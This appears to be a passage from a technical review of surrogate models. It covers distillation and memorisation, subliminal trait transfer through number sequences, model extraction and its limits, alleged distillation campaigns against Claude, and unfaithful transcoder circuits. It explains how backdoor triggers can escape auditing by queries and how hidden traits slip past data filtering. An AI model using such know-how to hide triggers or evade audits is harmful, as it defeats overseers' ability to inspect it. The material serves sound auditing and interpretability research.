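The student memorised less than the control in every family, although both had trained on the same passages and the student predicted new text better. In the Pythia experiment, the student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the control had not. Of the 706 passages the student did memorise, the other two models had also memorised 676, and these tended to be repetitive or otherwise easy to compress.

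Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Ordinary training pushes the model to give the exact next word a high probability, even in passages that are hard for a small model to predict. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, and a small student that can't match the teacher's confident predictions makes less certain ones. On passages that the teacher and control had memorised but the student had not, the student's predictions were indeed uncertain, and it gave the correct words low probabilities.

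Training on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities (hard distillation) gave the same overall memorisation rate, 0.07%, but the student inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, up from 18. An earlier study of machine translation, which also used hard distillation, found that students usually inherit their teachers' memorisation. How much a student inherits therefore depends on the training method and probably on the task.

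The student reproduced only 694 (21%) of the 3,327 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised. This reverses the refusal example, in which the surrogate stored answers and the target did not. Someone who tries to explain the teacher's completion of a passage by studying the student's more general prediction may find real patterns of grammar and topic but miss that the teacher was reproducing memorised text.

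Students can also lack abilities that the teacher conceals. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes teachers trained to suppress a skill and distils them into students with random starting weights. Borkar and colleagues summarise the result by saying that distillation discards unwanted behaviour, including the teacher's vulnerability to attempts to draw it out, and keeps the rest. This is useful for building a safer model, but an auditor who found no trace of the skill in the student would be wrong to clear the teacher.

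Changes of this kind may not show up in ordinary test scores. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can alter a model's fairness and social biases in ways that standard performance tests don't reflect.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that its training data don't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

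1. Instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student is usually a copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its replies. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference named them in 2.9%, and a student of the cat-loving teacher did so in 91.1%.

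They also ran a simpler experiment with handwritten digits. The teacher network had extra outputs that played no part in its training. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match these outputs on images of random noise. It saw no digits or labels during training, yet it classified digits with 75% accuracy. A student with different starting weights had an accuracy of 9.5%, about chance.

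A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0, the task output is $a$, and the extra output is $a + b$. Training the teacher on the task raises its $a$ to 1, so its extra output also becomes 1. Training a student from the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra output raises $a$ and $b$ equally, to 0.5 each. The student's task output is then 0.5, halfway to the teacher's, although it never trained on the task.

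In general, let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ record how much each matched output responds to each weight. For small changes, the outputs of teacher and student differ by $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

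$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can therefore move the student in the teacher's direction or leave it unaffected, but can't move it the opposite way, whatever the inputs are about. In a network that started from different weights, the same weight may have a different function, and the guarantee fails. The guarantee is also no longer exact over many steps, but Li and colleagues found that a weak pull towards the teacher persisted and accumulated.

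This seems to conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that sharing initial weights did not affect agreement. The likely reason is that the derivation assumes the teacher is still close to the shared starting weights, as a lightly fine-tuned language model is, whereas their image teachers had trained for 200 passes from random weights. Their test with $\lambda$ also showed that agreement depended on closeness to the teacher's final weights.

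### Does the student need the same starting weights?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required, because otherwise the two networks would not connect the same numbers with the same preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start helps a lot but isn't necessary. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. The middle column below gives the share of runs in which the student's probability of naming the animal was higher than every control's, and the last column gives the typical gain in those runs.

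| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 |

The small effects are real, since chance alone would very rarely put so many students above every control. With on-policy distillation, students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In that method the student sees the teacher's probabilities for all words, including animal names. Removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer in the cases tested, which suggests that much of it was probably easier to explain than the transfer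 through numbers.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights and keeps the original weights fixed. In their tests, the effect disappeared when the add-on was too small or too large, and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found the effect with full fine-tuning, but in much smaller models. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of replies under the standing instructions used in its training, but in 13% with no instructions, close to the original model's 9%.

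### Reading the teacher's traits off the student

Because of subliminal learning, removing every mention of a trait from the distillation data doesn't guarantee that the student won't have it. Testing the student on the same kind of data doesn't guarantee this either. Even if the student and teacher agree closely on number sequences, that doesn't show how either model will answer questions about animals.

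A preference found in the student may reveal one in the teacher, which could be useful if the teacher is hard to examine. But it could also come from the model that both started from, or from the fine-tuning itself. Li and colleagues could rule out both explanations for a preference for cats because their control student named cats only 2.9% of the time. An auditor would need a similar control, but if the teacher is closed, they may have no version of it without the trait. The absence of a preference in the student is even weaker evidence that the teacher lacks it, because transfer often fails, especially between different models.

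Even when both models have the trait, different things may trigger it. In Nief and colleagues' set-up, the teacher prefers cats because it is instructed to. The student's instructions don't mention cats, but begin "You are Qwen". Most of the preference returned when the researchers switched on the student's add-on weights only at the word "Qwen", and little of it returned when they switched them on everywhere else. Saying that the name Qwen in the prompt triggers the preference is therefore a good explanation of the student but a false one of the teacher.

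The teacher and student may still represent the preference in much the same way, even though an instruction activates it in the teacher and a name activates it in the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the preference to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers left students with almost no preference. Adding it to a model without the instruction produced numbers that passed the preference on. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers also gave the student a closely aligned direction.

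## How exact a copy can be made from a model's answers alone?

A thief can copy a company's model by training a student model on its answers, and an auditor might do the same to study it. Security researchers call this *model extraction*, and they have learned a lot about how exact the copy can be. Their results also apply to surrogates, because a thief and an outside auditor have the same evidence, the model's replies to their queries.

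### Four goals for a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four goals by what the copy has to match. Each goal would support a different kind of explanation.

| Goal | What the copy must match | What an explanation read off it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The correct answers | Claims about the task, such as which clues are enough to solve it |
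| Fidelity | The target's answers, mistakes included, on a stated distribution of inputs | Predictions of the target's answers on inputs of that kind |
| Functional equivalence | The target's answers on every possible input | Any claim about how the target's outputs depend on its inputs |
| Exact extraction | The target's architecture and weights | Claims about the target's workings, down to single units |

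A thief is usually content with the first goal, since customers pay for correct answers. A functionally equivalent copy would be far more useful to an auditor, because if changing an applicant's race never changed the copy's decision, it would never change the target's either. But even this copy might produce its answers differently from the target, like the two programs that add up whole numbers by different methods.

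Later papers often use "functional equivalence" for something weaker. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, call two classifiers $\epsilon$-functionally equivalent on a distribution $D$ if they give the same label with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ on an input drawn from $D$. This is top-1 agreement, the second row of the table. It does not measure whether the classifiers agree on inputs that $D$ rarely or never produces.

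### Three hardness results

A small network can hide a behaviour that queries will almost never find. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with *ReLU* units, a common type that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Three of these units can form a "tent", a function that is zero except on a narrow interval between $a$ and $b$:

$$t(x) = \frac{2}{b-a}\Big[\text{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big) + \text{ReLU}(x-b)\Big]$$

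The tent rises from 0 at $a$ to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at $b$. Now put a tent on each of $k$ input features and combine them with one more unit:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i(x_i) - (k-1)\Big)$$

This output is above zero only when all $k$ tents are above zero, because $k-1$ tents can't add up to more than $k-1$. If each feature has $p$ possible values and each tent covers just one of them, the output is above zero for a fraction $p^{-k}$ of all inputs.

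A query that returns zero rules out only one of the $p^k$ places where the response could be, so finding the response can take on the order of $p^k$ queries. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values, so with $k = 3$ the search can take $256^3$ queries, or about 16.8 million, although the network has only nine units in its tents. With $k = 10$, it can take about $10^{24}$.

A surrogate that always returned zero would pass almost any test against this network. If it matched the network on a million random inputs, the $3/n$ bound on its disagreement rate would be three in a million, 50 times the rate at which the network with $k = 3$ responds. The theorem already assumes the tester can send any input and see the network's raw scores, so freer querying would not help. For text, the same counting gives $10^{15}$ possible triggers if a trigger consists of the first three tokens of a prompt and the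 vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

Anyone who could read this network's weights would see the tents, but weights do not always make it easy to tell whether two networks are functionally equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that this problem is *NP-hard* even when both sets of weights are known, which means it belongs to a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. In their proof, one network always returns zero. The other takes a row of ones and zeros that selects numbers from a fixed list, and it returns something other than zero only if the selected numbers add up to a given total. The networks differ only if some selection reaches that total. A list of 100 numbers allows about $10^{30}$ selections, and when the numbers are long, no known shortcut works for every list.

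Jagielski and colleagues take a third result, about copies made by training, from earlier work on learning theory. To copy a network with random weights, a *statistical-query* learner, which uses only noisy averages over its data, can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Ordinary gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, is one such learner.

These are worst cases. Trained networks are not random, and many pairs are easy to compare. But someone who plants a secret trigger in a model is deliberately building the worst case, so an auditor looking for triggers can't assume an easy case.

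### What the answers leave undetermined

Even a perfect match on every input would not reveal the exact weights. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of 3 and 4, a bias (an added constant) of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. It contributes $2\,\text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2 + 1)$ to the next layer. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives $0.2\,\text{ReLU}(30x_1 + 40x_2 + 10)$, which equals the original contribution for every input. Reordering the units in a layer or adding dead units, which never contribute to the output, also leaves the answers unchanged. At best, an outsider can identify the set of networks that give these answers.

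A claim such as "unit 5 has the strongest activation" therefore has no basis in the target's answers, since the unit's number and the strength of its activation are both arbitrary. Other claims about the unit remain true after rescaling and reordering, such as that its incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 4 and that it switches on where $3x_1 + 4x_2 + 1$ is above zero.

Answers that cover only a limited range of inputs determine less about the model. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that units which stay on throughout the range act together as one linear map, so a copy need not identify them individually. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and one network adds the outputs of two units, $x_1 + 10$ and $x_2 + 10$. A second network adds $x_1 + x_2 + 10$ and $10$. All four units are always on and both networks give the same total, but "the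 second unit responds to $x_2$" is true only of the first network.

Labels without scores determine even less about the model. As Ito and colleagues note, multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by the same positive number changes none of its labels. But it can change the classifier's confidence. Multiplying scores of 2 and 0 by ten, for example, raises confidence in the first answer from 88% to practically 100%. A copy made from labels alone therefore can't show how confident the original model is.

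Outputs can still reveal a lot despite these limits. Liu and colleagues cite Charles Fefferman's 1994 proof that the outputs of a network with sigmoid units, an older smooth type, determine its architecture and weights up to trivial changes. So for these networks, the same outputs do imply the same workings, the half of the Model Assumption that fails for programs in general. But the theorem applies only if the outputs are known for every input, not just a sample, and it compares the target only with other networks of the same type. A surrogate of another kind could produce the same outputs in a different way.

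### Copies made by training

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a trained copy could match its target under very favourable conditions. The target was a network that classified small pictures of clothing with about 90% accuracy. They knew every detail of its training and could use the same pictures. They trained copies on the target's labels, some with the target's own random starting weights and data order, and some with different ones.

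| Inputs | Same starting weights and data order | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial pictures, altered to cause mistakes | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The copies fell short of 100% even with the same starting weights and data order, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to small variations in how graphics chips carry out the arithmetic. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity a copy reached in that study. Other trained copies have exceeded that figure. In another of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, copies of a network that read house numbers reached 97.6%, and Stanton and colleagues' student networks matched their teacher on more than 99% of handwritten test digits.

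A copy that matched all of the target's correct answers could reach 93.4% by reproducing only about a third of its mistakes.

Training several copies of the same target is an easy way to check any one of them. If two copies disagree about a picture, at least one of their answers comes from chance in the training, not from the target. Jagielski and colleagues found that nearly all of their 90 copies agreed on roughly the most typical half of the test pictures, so the disagreements were mostly about unusual ones. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence, because they can all make the same error.

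The target in a larger experiment was an image classifier with 193 million parameters that had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A copy trained on its answers to 1.3 million public images had 96.2% top-5 agreement with it, a looser measure that considers each model's five most likely answers. As a control, a network of the same design was trained on the ordinary labels instead of the target's answers, and it had 95.1% agreement. The target's answers therefore added about one percentage point of agreement.

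Coming close to a model's accuracy takes far fewer queries than copying the model exactly. A copy trained on 250 labels from the house-number network and many unlabelled pictures reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with the network's 97.4%. So few labels can't contain much detail about the network's particular mistakes.

### Copies made by solving for the weights

Some researchers work out a target's weights directly instead of training a copy. The output of a ReLU network is made up of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each crease marks where a unit switches on or off, so the creases contain information about the weights. Once the queries have determined every weight, the copy has no spare capacity to memorise individual answers.

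Jagielski and colleagues copied networks with one hidden layer using their raw scores at high precision. With up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test digits, and with 100,000 parameters they disagreed on two. Further training to correct errors brought agreement at 100,000 parameters to 100%. Adversarial examples built on these corrected copies fooled the original every time. This is strong evidence that the match extends beyond ordinary digits. However, fooling the original shows only that it made a mistake, and adversarial examples built on one network often fool others that are merely similar.

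Small errors in the weights can greatly reduce a copy's agreement with the original model. About one measurement in 10,000 went wrong, which produced one bad weight and then a bad bias for the whole unit. Agreement for one network with 128 hidden units fell to 80%, and the corrective training raised it to 99.75%.

Later work has extended direct recovery to deeper networks, and to targets that return only labels.

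| Work | What the target returns | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Raw scores | 1 | 99.98% agreement on test digits at 100,000 parameters, before corrective training |
| Foerster and colleagues | Raw scores | 2 | 16,721 parameters recovered in 98 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw scores | 8, with 8 units each | At least 99.7% of the weights that affect the output |
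| Ito and colleagues | Labels only | 4 or 6, with 16 units each | Over 98% agreement on random noise |

A count of recovered weights can overstate how exact a copy is. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that matter in one network and 99.7% in another, but the missing weights affected about a quarter of the input space. In the first network, nearly all the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. From the third layer to the eighth, between 90% and 95% were recoverable, and a single missing weight affected 23% of inputs. On inputs that didn't depend on missing weights, the copies' outputs were within about 0.04% of the target's.

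More queries do not recover every missing weight. The method learns about a unit at the points where that unit switches on or off. If an earlier unit is off at all of those points, the method cannot recover the weight between the two, even if both units are on at other points. With all earlier layers assumed known, doubling the number of switching points raised the share of inputs unaffected by missing weights from 74.1% to 74.8% in the second network. These shares are for random points in a huge box of possible inputs. Real pictures fill only a tiny part of that box, so the copies may do better or worse on them. The full method failed at the seventh layer of a network with 16 units per layer.

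Recovery from labels alone is newer. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports the first practical demonstration, but the method needed so many queries and so much computing that it was limited to networks with few units. Ito and colleagues were the first to carry out every step on trained deep networks using only labels. They measured agreement on random noise, although the networks were trained to classify digits and clothing. A network may well give most noise the same few labels, which would make 98% agreement easier to reach than it appears.

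Their method also recovers every unit except those that are dead or almost dead. The final unit in the tent network is almost dead, switching on so rarely that it contributes little to average agreement. A copy could therefore match nearly all of a target's units and still lack its hidden trigger.

All of these methods depend on strong assumptions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual ones: the copier knows the architecture and can send any numbers as input, and the target uses only ReLU units and computes with high precision. Commercial language models take text as input, contain attention heads, often sample their answers at random and may have a secret architecture. They are also much larger. The networks that Ito and colleagues recovered have about 14,000 parameters, and even GPT-2 small has nearly 9,000 times as many. Direct recovery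 therefore can't replace a trained copy for a frontier model.

### Reported copying of commercial models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns that month, and Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June.

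In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation. Their joint cybersecurity advisory names six companies and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, disputes the accusations in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He calls distillation a widely used technique and says the allegations are meant to hold back China's technology. Alibaba had not responded to the reporters' request for comment.

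Even if all the accusations are correct, they concern the copies' skill, not their fidelity to the original. Anthropic lists the abilities that the companies sought, mainly coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, but doesn't report how often any resulting model gives the same answers as Claude. The agencies' summary likewise describes the benefits as capabilities, shorter development times and lower costs. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, these campaigns aim at task accuracy. The house-number experiment shows how much accuracy a copy can gain from a few answers.

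There are also reasons to expect the copies to differ from Claude. According to the advisory, the companies drew on variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and a student model can't match all of its teachers where they disagree. Anthropic expects distilled models to lose many of its safeguards, so a copy could be as good as Claude at coding and still respond quite differently to a dangerous request. Sixteen million exchanges also wouldn't ensure that a copy had picked up rare behaviour, since the search for a single trigger of three pixel values can take slightly more than that.

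To measure how faithfully a suspected copy reproduces Claude, Anthropic could send both models the same new prompts and count how often the copy repeats Claude's mistakes. A comparable model never trained on Claude's answers would serve as the control.

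## Can a sparse replacement for a model's layers memorise what the model does not?

Even researchers who have a language model's weights can't interpret them. Much of the difficulty lies in the *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers*, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. They process each position in the text separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the active ones explains little.

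A transcoder, the wide surrogate for one such layer, has only a few units active at a time, and researchers hope that each has a single clear meaning. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with two equations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one *feature*. The feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs switch it on, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what it then adds to the output. Training minimises

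$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, a sparsity penalty that keeps most features at zero. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term the "faithfulness loss", but it measures only fidelity.

Replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder reduces circuit tracing to simple arithmetic. A feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its activation times the dot product of its output weights and the later feature's input weights. If the activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the first feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so it supports general claims. For one feature in GPT-2 small, a similar calculation from the weights alone showed that "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" were among the word pieces that activate it most,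 so it probably detects Polish surnames.

But the feature's weights belong to the transcoder, and concluding that GPT-2 itself has a surname detector requires a further inference. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) suggests that researchers underestimated the risk in this inference when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A *sparse autoencoder* also has many units, few of them active, but it only rebuilds the activations it receives, so it describes what those activations contain. A transcoder has to produce a layer's output from its input, and it can do so by a different calculation from the layer's.

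### From one layer to a whole model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output adds up what the features at every layer so far have written to it:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

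Here $a^k$ is the list of activations of the features that read at layer $k$. The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer replaced by its reconstruction and attention left unchanged.

This design makes circuits shorter. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does work this way, the shorter explanation is wrong.

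In one study, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and had the same most likely next token as the model on 50% of prompts. The test included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But errors build up from layer to layer, and a surrogate whose predictions differ from the model's this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

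To study a single prompt, researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adds the reconstruction error back in, so every MLP output matches the original. It also keeps the attention patterns fixed. Its answer on that prompt is therefore the same as the target model's. This agreement is no evidence for the circuit, because a transcoder with random weights would match just as well, with the error terms making up the difference.

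The size of the error terms is informative. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused a scrambled request to write malware, almost everything the graph showed for the scrambled words was error, so the graph did not show where the refusal came from.

Better evidence comes from making the same change in the model and its replacement and comparing the effects. Across pairs of features, the influence that the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. One layer after a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and used whichever layer gave the largest effect, so those tests could confirm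 only the rough structure of a circuit.

### A repeated data point

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can store an answer that the layer it imitates does not store. The layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU units per input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and a transcoder trained on such data recovers these units almost exactly. Olah then mixes in many copies of one point, $p$, whose first three inputs are 1 and whose other inputs are 0. The transcoder now grows an extra unit, which contributes

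$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. At the repeated point, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the unit's activation is 1. The unit then adds exactly $p$, which is the right answer. When only one of the three inputs is on, $p \cdot x$ is at most 1, so the unit stays off.

Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*. It is a one-entry version of the lookup table for refusals. The layer processes $p$ like any other input, so "this layer recognises $p$" is true only of the transcoder. If the layer had also memorised $p$, the same feature would describe the layer correctly.

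A sparse replacement learns these false datapoint features only when the fitting data repeat a point and training rewards sparse activity. Sparsity favours memorising because the layer's own method uses three active units at $p$, while a stored answer needs only one. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition and the sparsity pressure. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, memorising was only marginally worthwhile, but a datapoint feature still appeared.

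The transcoder's ordinary units for the three inputs also changed so that they stayed off at $p$. A unit such as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$ would do this, but it would also switch on when $x_2$ is −1 and the other inputs are 0, which the layer's own units for $x_1$ never do. Memorising one point can therefore distort the explanation of other points.

A complexity penalty normally discourages memorisation by penalising spare capacity, but here the sparsity penalty encourages it. The sparsity penalty applies only to the features that are active on an input, not to all the features that exist, and a lookup table with one active entry per input is as sparse as a surrogate can be. A held-out set from the same source wouldn't expose the memorisation, since 5% of it would be copies of $p$. Removing repeated inputs from the fitting data is a more direct remedy, although near-copies could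 remain.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

A small change to the input exposes the stored answer. A layer's *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the tables for the layer and for the datapoint feature with $\lambda = 1$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

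Raising $x_1$ slightly raises only $y_1$ in the layer, but the datapoint feature raises all three outputs. Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds the squared difference between the tables to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences over all entries, which is 6 in the example. Computing full tables for a real layer would be extremely expensive, so Olah compares the effects of a change in a random direction $v$, which gives the same result on average for a suitable constant $K$:

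$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\, v \rVert_2^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature, though the ordinary units for the three inputs stayed slightly distorted.

Training can also defeat the remedy by matching slopes with units that barely activate. At $x_1 = 1$, the unit $\text{ReLU}(100x_1 - 99.99)$ has a slope of 100 but an activation of only 0.01, so it adds little to a penalty on the sum of activations. Olah's experiments used a penalty that levels off as an activation grows. This comes closer to counting active units, so units with tiny activations have less of an advantage.

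A perfect match may not even be desirable. Olah believes that real models spread each feature over several neurons, which also serve other features. This sharing would add small entries to the Jacobian that are unrelated to the feature, and a good transcoder should leave them out.

Olah asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, with "low confidence throughout". The toy model shows that a transcoder can memorise what its layer does not, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. One exact input also makes up a twentieth of the toy model's data, which is much more repetition than a passage of ordinary text would normally get.

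### Skipping a step

Ordinary transcoders have limited room to depart from the model's computation because they must reproduce its state after every layer. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after each step, which would probably make them the same program. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this freedom can lead to unfaithful circuits, using a model whose workings are known because the researchers set its weights by hand.

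The target model has two MLP layers and four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, the leftmost neuron outputs 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both of their neurons output 0. The second layer's single neuron adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its output is above zero only when both pairs differ.

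The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but no feature at the second layer switched on. Instead, eight live features at the first layer acted as a lookup table for both layers. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the results of both layers at once. The other four detected a pair whose inputs are equal, and cancelled the corresponding results.

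A circuit read off this transcoder would run straight from the inputs to the answer, omitting the intermediate step. Switching off the second-layer neuron in the target model destroys the answer, so the model does rely on that step. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same data learned both steps correctly.

A held-out test on the intended inputs could not have revealed the mistake, because there are only 16 such inputs and the surrogate is right on all of them. By the usual definition the surrogate has not overfitted, since there are no new intended inputs for it to get wrong.

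The training loss favours the shortcut of having an early feature take over the work of later layers. The sparsity penalty for each feature increases with the length of the vector formed by joining all its output weights. Writing to four layers with equal strength makes that vector only $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as long as writing to one, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have four times the total length.

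One reader of an early write-up asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers found the test interesting but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because different methods of multiplying always give the same results.

Another reader believed that a single-step transcoder could be faithful on this task. The researchers replied that it could not, even if it reconstructed the output perfectly everywhere, because the real circuit has two steps. A single-step transcoder also cannot reconstruct the output perfectly for all real inputs. The target's output has a crease at $a - b = 2$ when $c$ and $d$ are less than 1 apart, but not when they are further apart. A single-step unit's crease has the same strength along its whole length, so no finite number of these units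 can match the target exactly. A test that covered enough inputs other than 1 and −1 would therefore expose the shortcut.

The same reader suggested that the transcoder had merely missed one middle-layer feature in one case. The researchers answered that the loss encourages such omissions and they were working on more cases.

### Shortcuts in language models

The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody has set the weights of one by hand. The same researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In circuits for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the answer came from features at the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used. With ordinary transcoders, the contribution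 built up steadily through the network.

Both results would be expected if cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts, but also if they work as intended, because representing a repeated feature once, where it first appears, also moves activity to early layers. The two Gemma transcoders came from different groups, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

The researchers' most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Ordinary transcoders showed two groups of features, one promoting words about selling and the other present-tense verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

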